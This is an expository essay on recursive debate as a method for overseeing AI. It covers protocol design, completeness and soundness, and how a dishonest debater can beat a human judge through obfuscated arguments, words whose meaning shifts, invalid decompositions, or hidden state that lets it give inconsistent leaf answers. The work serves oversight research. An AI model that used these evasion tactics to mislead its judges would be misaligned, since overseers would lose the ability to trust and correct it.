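# Recursive debate for AI oversight: when its verdict is well defined and when it is sound

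## What recursive debate is and what is asked of it

Recursive debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. One AI system gives an answer and defends it by splitting it into smaller claims. A second system looks for where the answer goes wrong. The debate then moves to one of the smaller claims, which the first system splits again, and so on until they reach a question that a person can answer quickly. The person's answer decides the whole debate. Researchers mostly intend debate as a training method, in which both systems learn from the reward for winning or losing. The rules should make correct answers the best way to win.

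Recursive debate belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Much of its theory comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that measures how much computing a problem takes. Complexity theorists have long studied how a verifier with little computing power can check the claims of a much more powerful machine.

### Why a person cannot simply check the answer

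Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of the models' outputs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*, distinguish tasks that people can do, tasks that they can only judge, and tasks that are too hard for them to judge directly. People can label images, so a model can learn the task by imitating them. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but people can recognise a good one, so a model can learn from their ratings. On harder tasks, people can't reliably judge an answer because it may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may any criticism of that criticism. In debate, this exchange continues until it reaches a point that a person can judge.

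Length alone can also make work too hard for a human to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts laws and contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but an expert would have to read an entire contract to produce a single training label. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. This is bad practice, but the task description does not forbid it, and even an expert could miss it in the finished paper.

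Rating such work by how good it looks makes things worse. In *Writeup*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to paying a physicist by how convincing a layperson finds the answers, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics.

In debate, the judge checks one small piece, which the two debaters have reached by arguing, instead of the whole. Irving and colleagues (2018) explain this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score. The move's quality depends on the enormous tree of possible continuations, and a single game between strong players is evidence about that tree. The analogy applies to debate only if the liar is at a disadvantage. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they add that whether this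 holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### A debate about a pull request

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the procedure with a pull request, the bundle of code changes that a programmer submits for review before they enter a shared codebase. Suppose a company wants to train a model to write large pull requests and cannot spare experts to read each one. Two AI systems debate each pull request instead. The prover is the debater who gives the answer, here the code, and splits it into subclaims. The opponent tests the prover's claims, here as a code reviewer. (The papers usually name the two Alice and Bob.)

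Each round starts from one claim, which in the first round is "this code does what the task requires". The prover supports the claim with subclaims, perhaps one for each function in the code. The opponent disputes one of them, for example by objecting that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The next round starts from the disputed subclaim, and neither debater returns to the other subclaims.

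The prover now defends the function by tracing it step by step on the disputed input and arguing that it returns the right value. The opponent objects to one step, saying that a library function called there does not behave as the prover claimed. The prover cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the documentation does not apply because the production environment runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look this up, so the judge checks the version number and declares a winner without having read the pull request.

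If the opponent is right about the version, the prover loses the whole debate, even if every other line of the code is correct. That seems fair, since the prover claimed that the code works. It is harder to justify letting the prover win outright for being right about the version, because the judge has seen none of the other functions. The only reason to trust that win is that the opponent wanted to beat the prover and attacked the point that seemed most promising. If the opponent attacks the wrong line, the judge can rule correctly on that line without learning whether the code works.

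Protocols (the rules of the debate together with its rewards) therefore differ most in how the subclaim is chosen. In the original version, the opponent chooses it. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover then chooses which one to debate next. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent draws a subclaim at random, with odds computed from the structure of the argument.

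### Trees, aggregators and the judge

The formal work represents this as a tree. A claim $x$ has $q$ subclaims $y_1, \ldots, y_q$, and each subclaim has a yes-or-no answer, written as a bit $z_i$. This split is called a decomposition, and $q$ is its width. An aggregator, a simple rule that all parties agree on before the debate, computes the answer to $x$ from the answers to the subclaims. The most common aggregator is AND, under which the claim holds only if every subclaim holds. Another is majority vote, which Li and colleagues use for the claim that some statistical assumption is justified. In their example, each subclaim concerns one published paper, and the assumption stands if most of the papers are correct and support it.

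A decomposition is valid if correct answers to the subclaims make the aggregator return the correct answer to the claim. This definition doesn't cover what happens when some of the answers are wrong. One wrong answer can change the result of an AND, while a majority vote with a wide enough margin gives the same result despite several.

Each subclaim may have its own subclaims, down to some depth $d$. The questions at the bottom, called leaves or base cases, must be small enough for the judge to answer directly.

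If the trace of the disputed function from the pull request has eight steps, a tree with $q = 2$ and $d = 3$ covers it exactly. The top claim is "steps 1 to 8 are correct", and the two claims below it are "steps 1 to 4 are correct" and "steps 5 to 8 are correct". The next level has four claims about two steps each, and the bottom level has eight leaves, one for each step. The aggregator is AND throughout. If step 6, the library call, is wrong, then its leaf is false, and so are "steps 5 to 6", "steps 5 to 8" and the top claim, while every other claim in the tree is true. An opponent who knows this chooses steps 5 to 8, then steps 5 to 6, then step 6, and after these three choices the judge answers only one of the eight leaf questions.

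In general, the tree has $q^d$ leaves and the debate passes through $d$ choices. With $q = 2$ and $d = 20$ there are more than a million leaves, but the judge still answers only one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the same halving works for checking any proof step by step, where a check of $T$ steps gives a tree of width 2 and depth $\log T$. The trace of such a check is an implicit proof, meaning that the prover supplies pieces of it when asked and nobody writes it out in full.

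The 2018 paper already halved claims in this way to count prime numbers. The prover states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of them lie in the lower half. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false, and the opponent says which. The halving continues until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The aggregator is addition, so the answers are counts instead of bits.

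The theory models the judge as an oracle, a function $\mathcal{O}$ that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. The debaters and the rules of the debate can query this function, but nobody can inspect how it produces its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in training, only the queries made under the rules at the end of a debate take human time, because the debaters rely on their own predictions of what a person would answer.

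The oracle's answers also define what counts as true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which considers a fallible human checker, observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. This assumption is harmless when the last question is about a version number, but it is much larger when the question is whether a contract clause is reasonable.

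### Completeness and soundness

A working protocol provides two guarantees from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that a prover with a correct answer and an argument of the required kind can win. Soundness means that a prover with a wrong answer loses, or at least earns less than an honest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined this precisely in 2023 for yes-or-no questions on which the prover argues for "yes". Their definition uses two numbers $c$ and $s$ with $1 \geq c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s \geq 0$. A protocol has completeness $c$ if, whenever the true answer is "yes", an honest prover wins with probability at least $c$ against every possible opponent. It has soundness $s$ if, whenever the true answer is "no", an honest opponent keeps the prover's chance of winning at or below $s$, whatever the prover does. The honest debater must achieve this with limited computing time,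 while the dishonest one has no limit. With $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, the honest side always wins. If the numbers are closer together, one can repeat the debate and take the majority result. Some later protocols give a weaker guarantee that bounds the prover's average reward over many questions, which is why the plain definition above says "or earns less".

An oversight method can tolerate failures of completeness more easily than failures of soundness. When completeness fails, the method rejects some correct pull requests because the prover cannot find the right kind of argument for them. The company loses good code and some training signal, but it can detect the loss. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, the prover's average payoff falls below a threshold known in advance. When soundness fails, the method accepts broken code. Training then reinforces whatever produced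 that code, and the scores look the same as they would if the method were working.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) relies on this asymmetry. Its protocol needs stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims cannot change the conclusion much. A prover with a true but unstable argument loses, and the paper describes stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety".

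A protocol can be sound but useless, as it is when the prover always loses. Beth Barnes, who led the 2019 experiments with Christiano and others, commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that one can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, and that the difficulty has been telling the honest arguments of that kind from the dishonest ones. Irving and colleagues had also asked that safe methods stay competitive with unsafe ones, and a method that rejects too many correct answers will not be competitive.

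### From 2018 to 2026

The 2018 proposal showed that a judge with very little computing power can settle an enormous class of problems if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019 then exposed obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. Theoretical work resumed in 2023, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave protocols for honest debaters with limited computing power. Prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and repaired an error in its main theorem, in the definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The same three and Brown-Cohen then published the protocol with random draws, whose guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also adds to this theory. In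 *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that nearly all of this work analyses a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. They argue that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean that training will find it.

### Two questions about any such protocol

In the 2019 experiments, the verdict often depended on which path the debate took through the tree of subquestions. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument about unfamiliar physics, and Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater would claim to have meant whatever was most convenient for the part under attack. A subclaim could mean different things on different paths, so the prover could answer every attack without having a single argument that held up throughout. Lechner and colleagues rule this out by definition, requiring each question to have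 exactly one answer that a prover can defend against every possible reply.

Soundness concerns what we must assume about the debaters, the arguments and the judge before we can expect a false answer to lose. A debate can have a definite verdict and still be unsound. Suppose the prover splits "this code is correct" into "it compiles" and "it passes the test I wrote", joined by AND. Both subclaims are true, so the prover wins on every path, even though the code returns the wrong value on an input that the test leaves out.

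The decomposition in this example was invalid, but a debate over a valid tree can also give the wrong result. In the eight-step trace with an error in step 6, the tree's only verdict is that the prover is wrong. An opponent who knows there is an error but not where it is can only guess at each split, so the opponent reaches step 6 in one debate out of eight and the prover wins the other seven.

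## When a tree of subquestions has a single correct answer

A debate follows only one path through the tree of subquestions, but its verdict is about the claim at the top. The tree therefore needs an answer of its own, one that does not depend on where the debate happens to go. Li and colleagues compute this answer from the bottom up. The judge answers each leaf, the aggregator turns the answers to a group of subclaims into an answer to the claim above them, and this continues up to the top. Write $v(u)$ for the value of a question $u$ in the tree. At a leaf, $v(u)$ is simply the judge's answer to $u$. Anywhere else, $u$ has subclaims $u_1, \ldots, u_q$ and an aggregator $\phi_u$, and

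$$v(u) = \phi_u\big(v(u_1), \ldots, v(u_q)\big).$$

The value of the tree is the value of its top question.

In a small version of the social science example, an agent claims that a statistical assumption holds because at least two of three published papers are correct and support it. Each paper's value is the AND of two leaves, "the analysis is correct" and "the paper supports the assumption". The judge would answer yes to both for papers A and C. Paper B's analysis is correct, but it does not support the assumption. The papers therefore have the values 1, 0 and 1, and the majority vote returns 1.

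An honest prover doesn't lose if a debate over this tree ends on paper B's second leaf, where the judge answers no. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the prover states an answer to every subclaim on the way down and wins if the judge's answer to the last question matches its own. A prover who states the correct value at every node therefore wins on every path. If the prover misstates the value at the top, it must also misstate the value of at least one subclaim, because otherwise the aggregator would return the right value. The same holds for that subclaim, and so on down the tree, so at least one path leads to a leaf where the prover's answer is wrong, although the debate may not take that path.

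### What can leave a tree without a value

The calculation starts at the leaves, so the tree must have some. In the discussion under his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski imagines a debater who never reaches one. The debater claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. The debater can defend 2 + 3 = 6 by citing 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. Each step is good reasoning, since 2 + 2 would be 5 if 2 + 3 were 6. Each claim must have the same truth value as the next, so the claims are either all true or all false, but without a leaf the tree doesn't determine which. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the tree a fixed depth $d$, so that every path ends after $d$ splits.

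Circular arguments cause similar trouble. Suppose paper A counts as reliable if paper B does, and B counts as reliable if A does. Then both could be reliable or both unreliable. If instead A is reliable exactly when B is unreliable, and B is reliable exactly when A is, no combination of answers is consistent. A depth limit would stop the recursion, but the judge could then face the same question at the bottom that was too hard at the top. A better safeguard is to require every subclaim to be smaller than its claim by some measure that can't keep shrinking forever. Repeatedly halving an eight-step trace meets this requirement, since the pieces have four steps, then two, then one.

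A question can appear in two branches without causing harm as long as the judge answers it the same way both times. If two branches of an argument about a contract both ask whether thirty days is a reasonable time to pay, and the judge says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, the value of the tree depends on which day's answer one uses. The formal models exclude this by treating the judge as a function of the question alone, although a real person's answer may also depend on what the debaters said before reaching the question. Repeated questions can also make a tree look more thorough than it is. Li and colleagues point out that an AND over $q$ copies of one question is worth no more than a single answer to it.

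The parties also have to choose the aggregator before the debate. With the values 1, 0 and 1, a majority vote returns 1 and an AND returns 0, so a prover who could pick the rule after seeing which papers fail could get either result. Li and colleagues let the prover invent the tree during the debate, but they require all parties to agree on one aggregation algorithm at the start. The algorithm takes the claim and its subclaims as input, so it can use a majority vote for a body of literature and an AND for a single paper.

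### Questions that change their meaning

A tree can meet all these conditions and still have no single value if a question means different things in different places. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their physics debates. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the trapped air. The argument fails on either reading, but a debater who switches between them can defend both parts of it.

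| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "If so, the water spills over" | Both (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | true | false | false |
| The ice and the air | false | true | false |
| Whichever suits the part under attack | true | true | true |

If a statement has only two readings, the opponent can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one the prover intends. Barnes and colleagues were more worried about concepts that nobody can define precisely in the amount of text the judge can read, because more than one reading always remains. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous statement, since the honest debater will have to make some too.

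They also describe a formal version, in which a computation runs for $2^n$ steps and uses more memory than the whole debate transcript could hold. The prover claims a false final state and splits the computation in half, as in the eight-step trace. In the trace, the opponent could tell which half was wrong because the claims about each step were exact. Here the prover can give only a short description of the state at the midpoint, and after a couple of splits, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are described only vaguely too. A huge number of exact midpoint states may fit the description of the beginning, and a huge number that of the end, even though none fits both. The opponent would need to ask far too many questions to find the faulty half.

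The proposed remedy is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the other debater, taken just after that debater wrote the disputed text, and may show the judge the reply. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adapt its answer to the attack.

In one of their examples, the prover claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The opponent asks a copy of the prover what "between" means. If the range leaves out 5, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in it. If the range includes 5, both counts are right but the split is invalid, because it counts 5 twice. Once the copy has answered, the opponent knows which fault to attack. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

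Barnes and colleagues report that, in the complexity model, this extends debate from PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, a class in which even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. They claim only that it seems to help in debates between people. They expect any strategy that defeats it to combine evasive answers with inconsistent ones. They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, which would be a pair of strategies that neither debater would want to abandon. Each debater wants to agree with its own copies but stay unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of it. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it.

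### What the person at the top meant

In a comment under the write-up, a member of the team used the remedy to define a question's meaning as whatever a snapshot of its author, taken at the time of writing, would say it meant. This definition suits the subquestions because debaters write them, and a debater is a program that developers can copy and save. The team member was less sure how to define the meaning of the top question, which comes from a person.

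Suppose a manager asks whether a pull request does what the task requires, and the dispute comes down to whether the code has to run on an old version of a library. The manager may never have heard of that version. If the snapshot of the manager at the moment of asking would answer "I don't know", the question has no definite meaning on the point that decides the debate. Letting the manager learn about the library before saying what the question meant would make the meaning depend on what people tell the manager and in what order, so two debates about the same pull request could become debates about different questions. The team member left open whether a question's meaning may include things the asker did not know when asking.

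Conditional answers would close part of this gap. In the team member's example, someone asks, in effect, whether to eat whatever a debater thinks they should eat tonight. The asker can't say whether this is the same as asking "should I eat potatoes tonight?", but can say that it is the same if the debater favours potatoes. The manager might likewise say that if the company's servers run the old version, the code has to work on it. Conditional answers don't help where the asker has no rule to apply. Another reader of the write-up gave the example "are viruses alive?", which has no correct answer until somebody chooses a definition of life. For such questions, the asker has to choose the definition before the debate starts, or accept that the debaters have partly written the question the tree settles.

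### When two trees for one question agree

These conditions give each tree one value, but two trees for the same question can still disagree. Suppose the vote among papers returns 1, but a second agent tests the statistical assumption on the project's own data, with a tree that returns 1 only if three diagnostic checks all pass. One check fails, so the second tree returns 0. Neither tree is circular or endless, the judge is consistent, and the wording is clear. If the assumption has one correct answer, at least one of the two decompositions is invalid.

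Li and colleagues exclude such conflicts through their definition of an aggregator. Let $L(x)$ be the correct answer to a claim $x$. The aggregator $M_D$ is an algorithm that takes the claim $x$, the subclaims $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_q)$ and a list of answers $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_q)$. It accepts or rejects the decomposition $(x, y)$ whatever the answers are. If it rejects, its output is $\bot$, a symbol that stands for no answer. If it accepts, its output is 0 or 1, and the definition requires that

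$$M_D(x, y, z) = L(x) \quad \text{whenever } z_i = L(y_i) \text{ for every } i.$$

The leaves have correct values because the judge answers them correctly. If all the subclaims of a claim have correct values, an accepted decomposition gives the claim its correct value too. Every finite tree for $x$ that uses only accepted decompositions therefore has the value $L(x)$ at the top, so all such trees agree. An aggregator that accepted both the vote and the diagnostic checks would violate the definition.

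### Who checks that a decomposition is valid

The debate is held because nobody knows the correct answer $L(x)$ in advance, so the aggregator can't test a decomposition by comparing its result with that answer. It has to judge the decomposition from the claim and the subclaims alone. This is easy for a trace, because steps 1 to 4 and steps 5 to 8 together clearly make up steps 1 to 8. It is much harder to judge whether a majority of published papers settles a statistical question, since a whole field can share a mistake.

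Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that human judgement can easily verify that the aggregator has the property in the definition. They also allow the aggregator to reject decompositions that are hard to check, even if they are valid, and a debater who proposes a rejected decomposition loses immediately. They consider the aggregator still useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. If it accepts only a few standard forms, such as cutting a trace in half, people can check those forms once, before any debate. If it has to handle new kinds of argument, somebody has to judge each new decomposition, and the debate depends on more human judgements than the one at the leaf.

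An aggregator that rejects too much makes debate less complete, because some true claims with unusual arguments lose, but it doesn't make debate unsound. Debate becomes unsound when the aggregator accepts a bad decomposition, as with the pull request that compiles and passes the prover's own test.

The 2019 debates suggest that people do not reliably spot bad decompositions. Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest side often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were individually true. The honest side seemed to do worse when it could only attack this framework than when it presented its own argument. The researchers therefore had both debaters argue constructively and allowed objections to an argument's overall structure as well as to single claims. An objection to the structure can become the subject of the next round, so the opponent looks for invalid decompositions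 and the judge considers them only when the opponent objects. The tree can also include validity as a subclaim that the opponent can attack like any other, such as "if so, the water spills over" in the iceberg argument.

### Arguments that never end

Both ways of checking assume that the argument eventually reaches something a person can settle. Demski asked whether debate could work on a different assumption. He began with AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always a way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He then assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including bad arguments offered as defeaters. The debaters take turns rebutting each other, and the judge assesses each contribution as if nobody will rebut it.

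In terms of trees, each argument stands unless the reply to it stands, so the aggregator is NOT. If the last argument counts as standing because nobody had time to answer it, the opening claim survives after an even number of replies and falls after an odd number. This does no harm if the debaters run out of replies before they run out of time. But if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing reply, whoever argues last wins. Demski feared that a losing debater would keep arguing in the hope of being last. He proposed giving one point for a convincing rebuttal and taking two points from the debater whose argument it defeats, so that a debater with nothing honest left to say would do better to concede.

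Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that no scoring rule can favor honesty when every argument has a convincing reply, because honest and dishonest debaters then face the same game. The penalty can even help a liar. If the first debater lies, the second concedes, because an honest rebuttal would invite a dishonest one and the second debater would lose two points. Demski accepted this and fell back on the weaker hope that debaters in training will find it harder to come up with dishonest rebuttals than honest ones. Shah's own argument assumes that honest arguments eventually leave no convincing reply and that debates are long enough to reach that point, so that the honest side always has the last word.

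A time limit alone does not ensure that the judge can settle the claims at the leaves. In answer to Demski (2020), *How should AI debate be judged?*, Paul Christiano started from a debate with no time left, in which the judge gives a best guess. That guess can serve as a leaf answer only if the claim is small enough for the judge to settle.

### Whether there is a tree to find

Shah also argued that debate assumes a version of factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can handle hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. The strong version says that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine their answers into the right one. The weak version requires that every question with a correct answer has some tree in which a person can verify each leaf, and can verify each higher answer given the answers below it. It also requires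 that the person never accept a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers, which is the validity condition again. Shah argued that debate needs only the weak version because the debaters have to find the tree, which they must be capable enough to do.

Given such a tree, his proof that honesty wins is short. An honest prover states the answers to the subquestions, and the opponent must dispute one of them or concede. Each dispute brings the debate one level closer to a leaf, where the judge confirms the prover's answer. Demski objected that the opponent might do neither. The debater who believes that 2 + 2 = 5 can ignore the honest tree, present the endless tree and insist that the honest one contains an error somewhere. The proof therefore needs a rule that keeps the debate inside the prover's tree. Shah preferred rules under which each side has to examine the other's argument, but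 Demski pointed out that the OpenAI rules from 2019 let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Shah suggested following both debaters' arguments in parallel, which doubles the work. The protocol of Li and colleagues avoids this difficulty because only the prover splits claims.

The larger disagreement was over whether the trees exist. Shah had tried to derive weak factored cognition from Demski's assumption about defeaters. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If he ate fish and no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but no argument of any length supports it, so it has no tree. Shah replied that the honest answer is that nobody can tell from the available information, and that by "correct" he had meant an answer that arguments can justify until no defeaters remain. Demski answered that the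 assumption then no longer covers every question with a correct answer, and Shah agreed that defeaters alone do not seem to imply weak factored cognition. Demski's objection seems right, and it also limits what the value of a tree can mean. The value is the answer that people would reach by checking every piece, so it cannot include facts that no checkable argument can establish.

A tree can also exist but be too deep for the debate. A researcher who had worked on the debate rules noted in the same discussion that an answer whose tree fits within the depth limit will beat answers that only deeper trees support. If the debaters know something that no argument within the limit can show to a person, they have no incentive to say it. Shah wrote that debates of limited length would need every question to have a checkable tree of at most some depth $N$, which he thought was "presumably not true".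 Under the completeness theorem of Li and colleagues, an honest prover always wins if a suitable tree of depth $d$ exists for the question and the prover can work out its decompositions and answers. If there is no such tree, the theorem does not guarantee that a prover who gives the true answer will win.

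## Why leaf answers must be given without sight of the debate

In the trees of Li and colleagues, each leaf is a question that the judge can answer without the prover's help, such as which version of a library a server runs. In prover-estimator debate, the judge instead checks a small piece of a proof, which the prover supplies only when the debate reaches it. Nobody has written down the rest of the proof. If the prover knows which piece the judge is about to check, it can make up one that passes, even if that piece contradicts what it would supply on another path. Every piece the judge might see then looks right, even though the pieces don't fit together into a proof.

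### A proof that nobody writes out

In the paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an implicit proof as a string of bits $u = (u_1, \ldots, u_m)$. Each leaf $i$ has a set $S_i$ of positions in this string, and $u_{S_i}$ denotes the bits at those positions. The correct answer to the leaf is $\mathcal{O}(u_{S_i})$, the judge's verdict on those bits alone. The answer at the top therefore depends on the whole string, though the judge reads only a few of its bits.

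For the eight-step trace, the string is the trace itself, with one bit for what each step writes. Most steps also read a bit that an earlier step wrote. Suppose steps 5 and 7 both read the bit from step 3. The judge then needs bits 3 and 5 to check step 5, and bits 3 and 7 to check step 7. If the prover gives bit 3 as 0 when the debate reaches step 5 and as 1 when it reaches step 7, both steps can look correct even though no run of the program contains them both.

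### Four vertices and three colours

A small example from graph theory shows how much a prover gains by seeing the path. A graph has four points, called vertices, labelled A, B, C and D. A line, called an edge, joins each pair of vertices, so there are six edges. A valid colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. The prover falsely claims that three colours are enough. Every two vertices share an edge, so all four need different colours.

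The implicit proof is a list of four colours, one for each vertex. The tree has six leaves, one for each edge, and at each leaf the judge checks that that edge's two ends have different colours. The aggregator is AND.

Suppose the prover sees which edge the debate has reached. At AB, it says A is red and B is blue. At AD, it says A is red and D is blue. It can name two different colours at every edge in this way, so it always wins. Suppose instead that the prover sees only the original claim and the name of one vertex, and answers with a colour. When it receives "A", it can't tell whether the debate is at AB, AC or AD, so it must give the same colour in all three cases. Its four possible answers therefore make up one colouring. With three colours for four vertices, at least two vertices share a colour, and the edge between them fails.

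| Edge | Answers if the prover sees the edge | Answers if it sees one vertex at a time |
|---|---|---|
| AB | red, blue | red, blue |
| AC | red, blue | red, green |
| AD | red, blue | red, red (fails) |
| BC | red, blue | blue, green |
| BD | red, blue | blue, red |
| CD | red, blue | green, red |

When the prover sees the edge, working out the tree from the bottom up doesn't reveal the problem. All six leaves have the value 1, so the AND returns 1. The tree has a single value, but it is the wrong one, because the leaves don't all refer to the same colouring. "The colour of B" has changed its meaning between leaves, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. In symbols, a prover who sees the edge can win if

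$$\text{for every leaf } S \text{ there is a proof } w \text{ with } \mathcal{O}(w_S) = 1.$$

The claim that three colours are enough says something stronger:

$$\text{there is a proof } w \text{ with } \mathcal{O}(w_S) = 1 \text{ for every leaf } S.$$

Asking about each vertex separately forces the prover to meet the stronger condition, but the opponent still has to find the failing edge. An opponent who picks an edge at random finds AD in only one debate in six. An opponent who can question the prover beforehand, as the estimator can in the proofs about prover-estimator debate, can collect all four colours and see which edge fails. If the proof is long, the opponent may not have time to collect every piece.

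### The rule in the final round

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this form of questioning into the last round of their protocol. When the debate reaches a leaf with the set of positions $S$, the protocol evaluates the prover "with no other debate context" to obtain each bit in $S$, and passes these bits to the judge. The prover's input is only the original question $x$ and a position $j$. If $A$ stands for the prover's strategy, each bit is

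$$\tilde{u}_j = A(x, j),$$

where the tilde marks the string as the prover's supposed proof, which may be wrong. The prover does see the leaf when it says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, but that statement has no effect on the bits. The paper concludes that the prover's answers at the bottom "must correspond to a single consistent proof", and uses this to limit what a dishonest prover can earn in the last round.

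In the formal model, this conclusion follows because the prover is a mathematical function, so it always gives the same output for the same input. Developers who apply the rule to a language model have to make sure that the input is the same on every path and that nothing else influences the answer.

Even if the prover cannot see the debate, the question itself can reveal the leaf. Suppose the protocol opens a fresh session and asks for the colours of A and B together. The prover can answer "red and blue" to this and every other question about a pair. The protocol therefore has to ask about A and B in separate sessions, and word the question about A the same way whichever edge the judge is checking. It can ask for both bits of a colour at once, because checking any edge at a vertex uses both. Two bits have four possible values, so the judge has to reject the unused one, or the prover could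 use it as a fourth colour.

The same model also has to answer every question. Suppose one model answers for the first vertex in each edge's name and always says red, while another answers for the second and always says blue. All six edges would pass, although neither model has seen the debate or even the edge. B would be blue at AB and red at BC. A developer could cause something similar by accident, for example by sending some questions to a newer version of the model.

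A single model can use the same trick if it can tell whether it is answering for the first vertex or the second. It might learn this from shared memory, a file left by the earlier session or a running count of requests. With that one bit of information, a prover could defeat the test and "prove" that two colours are enough for any graph. AI agents that keep notes or share a workspace therefore need stricter separation than a model whose only input is its prompt.

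Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might give A different colours in different sessions. Strictly speaking, there is then no single proof, but the test still works if the random numbers are independent of the path. If the model colours all four vertices this way, at least one edge always fails. The six edges' chances of failing therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one edge fails with probability at least 1/6. The random numbers can be drawn fresh for each question, or one can be drawn before the debate and used throughout. Random seeds numbered in the order of the questions don't work, because the model can tell from them which question came first.

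### What the rule costs an honest prover

An honest prover has to be consistent too, and this is harder than it sounds. Take a triangle, with three vertices and three edges. The claim that three colours are enough is now true, and six colourings prove it, since there are three choices for the first vertex, two for the second and one for the third. Suppose an honest model works out a valid colouring afresh for every question and picks one of the six at random. Its colour for A is then equally likely to be red, blue or green, and so is its colour for B. The two answers come from separate sessions, so the chance that they are the same is

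$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The judge therefore rejects one leaf in three, although the claim is true and each answer came from a valid proof. Even a model that uses the same colouring nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one at random, gives clashing answers on about 6% of its leaves.

Turning off the randomness does not solve the problem by itself. A model might assign almost equal probability to all three colours for each vertex, with red slightly ahead. If it always gives the most likely answer, it outputs red for A, B and C.

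The honest prover needs one canonical proof, chosen by some rule from all the valid ones. For the triangle, it could always use the valid colouring that comes first in alphabetical order, with A blue, B green and C red. It has to work out the relevant part of that colouring again for every question. This is easy for a triangle, but in a large graph, the alphabetically first colouring can be much harder to find than any valid one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include this demand in the condition for completeness, which requires a single strategy that returns the right bit at every position of one implicit proof, and the right answer to every subclaim, on all but a small share of questions.

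Some proofs have a canonical form. A program without random steps has only one correct trace on a given input, so honest provers who separately work out the same bit of the trace will agree. Arguments in ordinary language rarely have a canonical form. An argument that a contract's payment terms are consistent could count thirty days from delivery or from the invoice date. Either convention may work, but an argument that uses one for clause 4 and the other for clause 9 may fail. If the original question doesn't settle the convention, the prover has to choose the same one in every session, though it cannot look up its earlier choices.

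Fresh sessions also remove context that honest debaters rely on. Barnes and colleagues expected that breaking a small piece off an argument would create a lot of ambiguity. Their rules let the judge read earlier rounds to find out what the claims in the last round meant. A reader of their write-up asked whether an honest debater could get into trouble by using $x$ for 2 in one place and, after squaring it, for 4 in another. The reader thought the context would make clear which value the debater meant. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, the prover doesn't have that context, so an honest proof needs separate positions for the two values, and the question about each position has to make sense on its own.

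### What the prover can still choose

The rule covers only the pieces of proof at the bottom of the tree. Higher up, the prover still sees the current claim and the estimator's probability for it when choosing how to split the claim, and it sees the subclaims' probabilities when choosing which one to debate. It may therefore build different trees in different debates about the same question. This is harmless if every split is valid, since all the trees then test the same underlying proof. For example, the AND has the same value whether the prover groups the six edges by vertex or lists them alphabetically.

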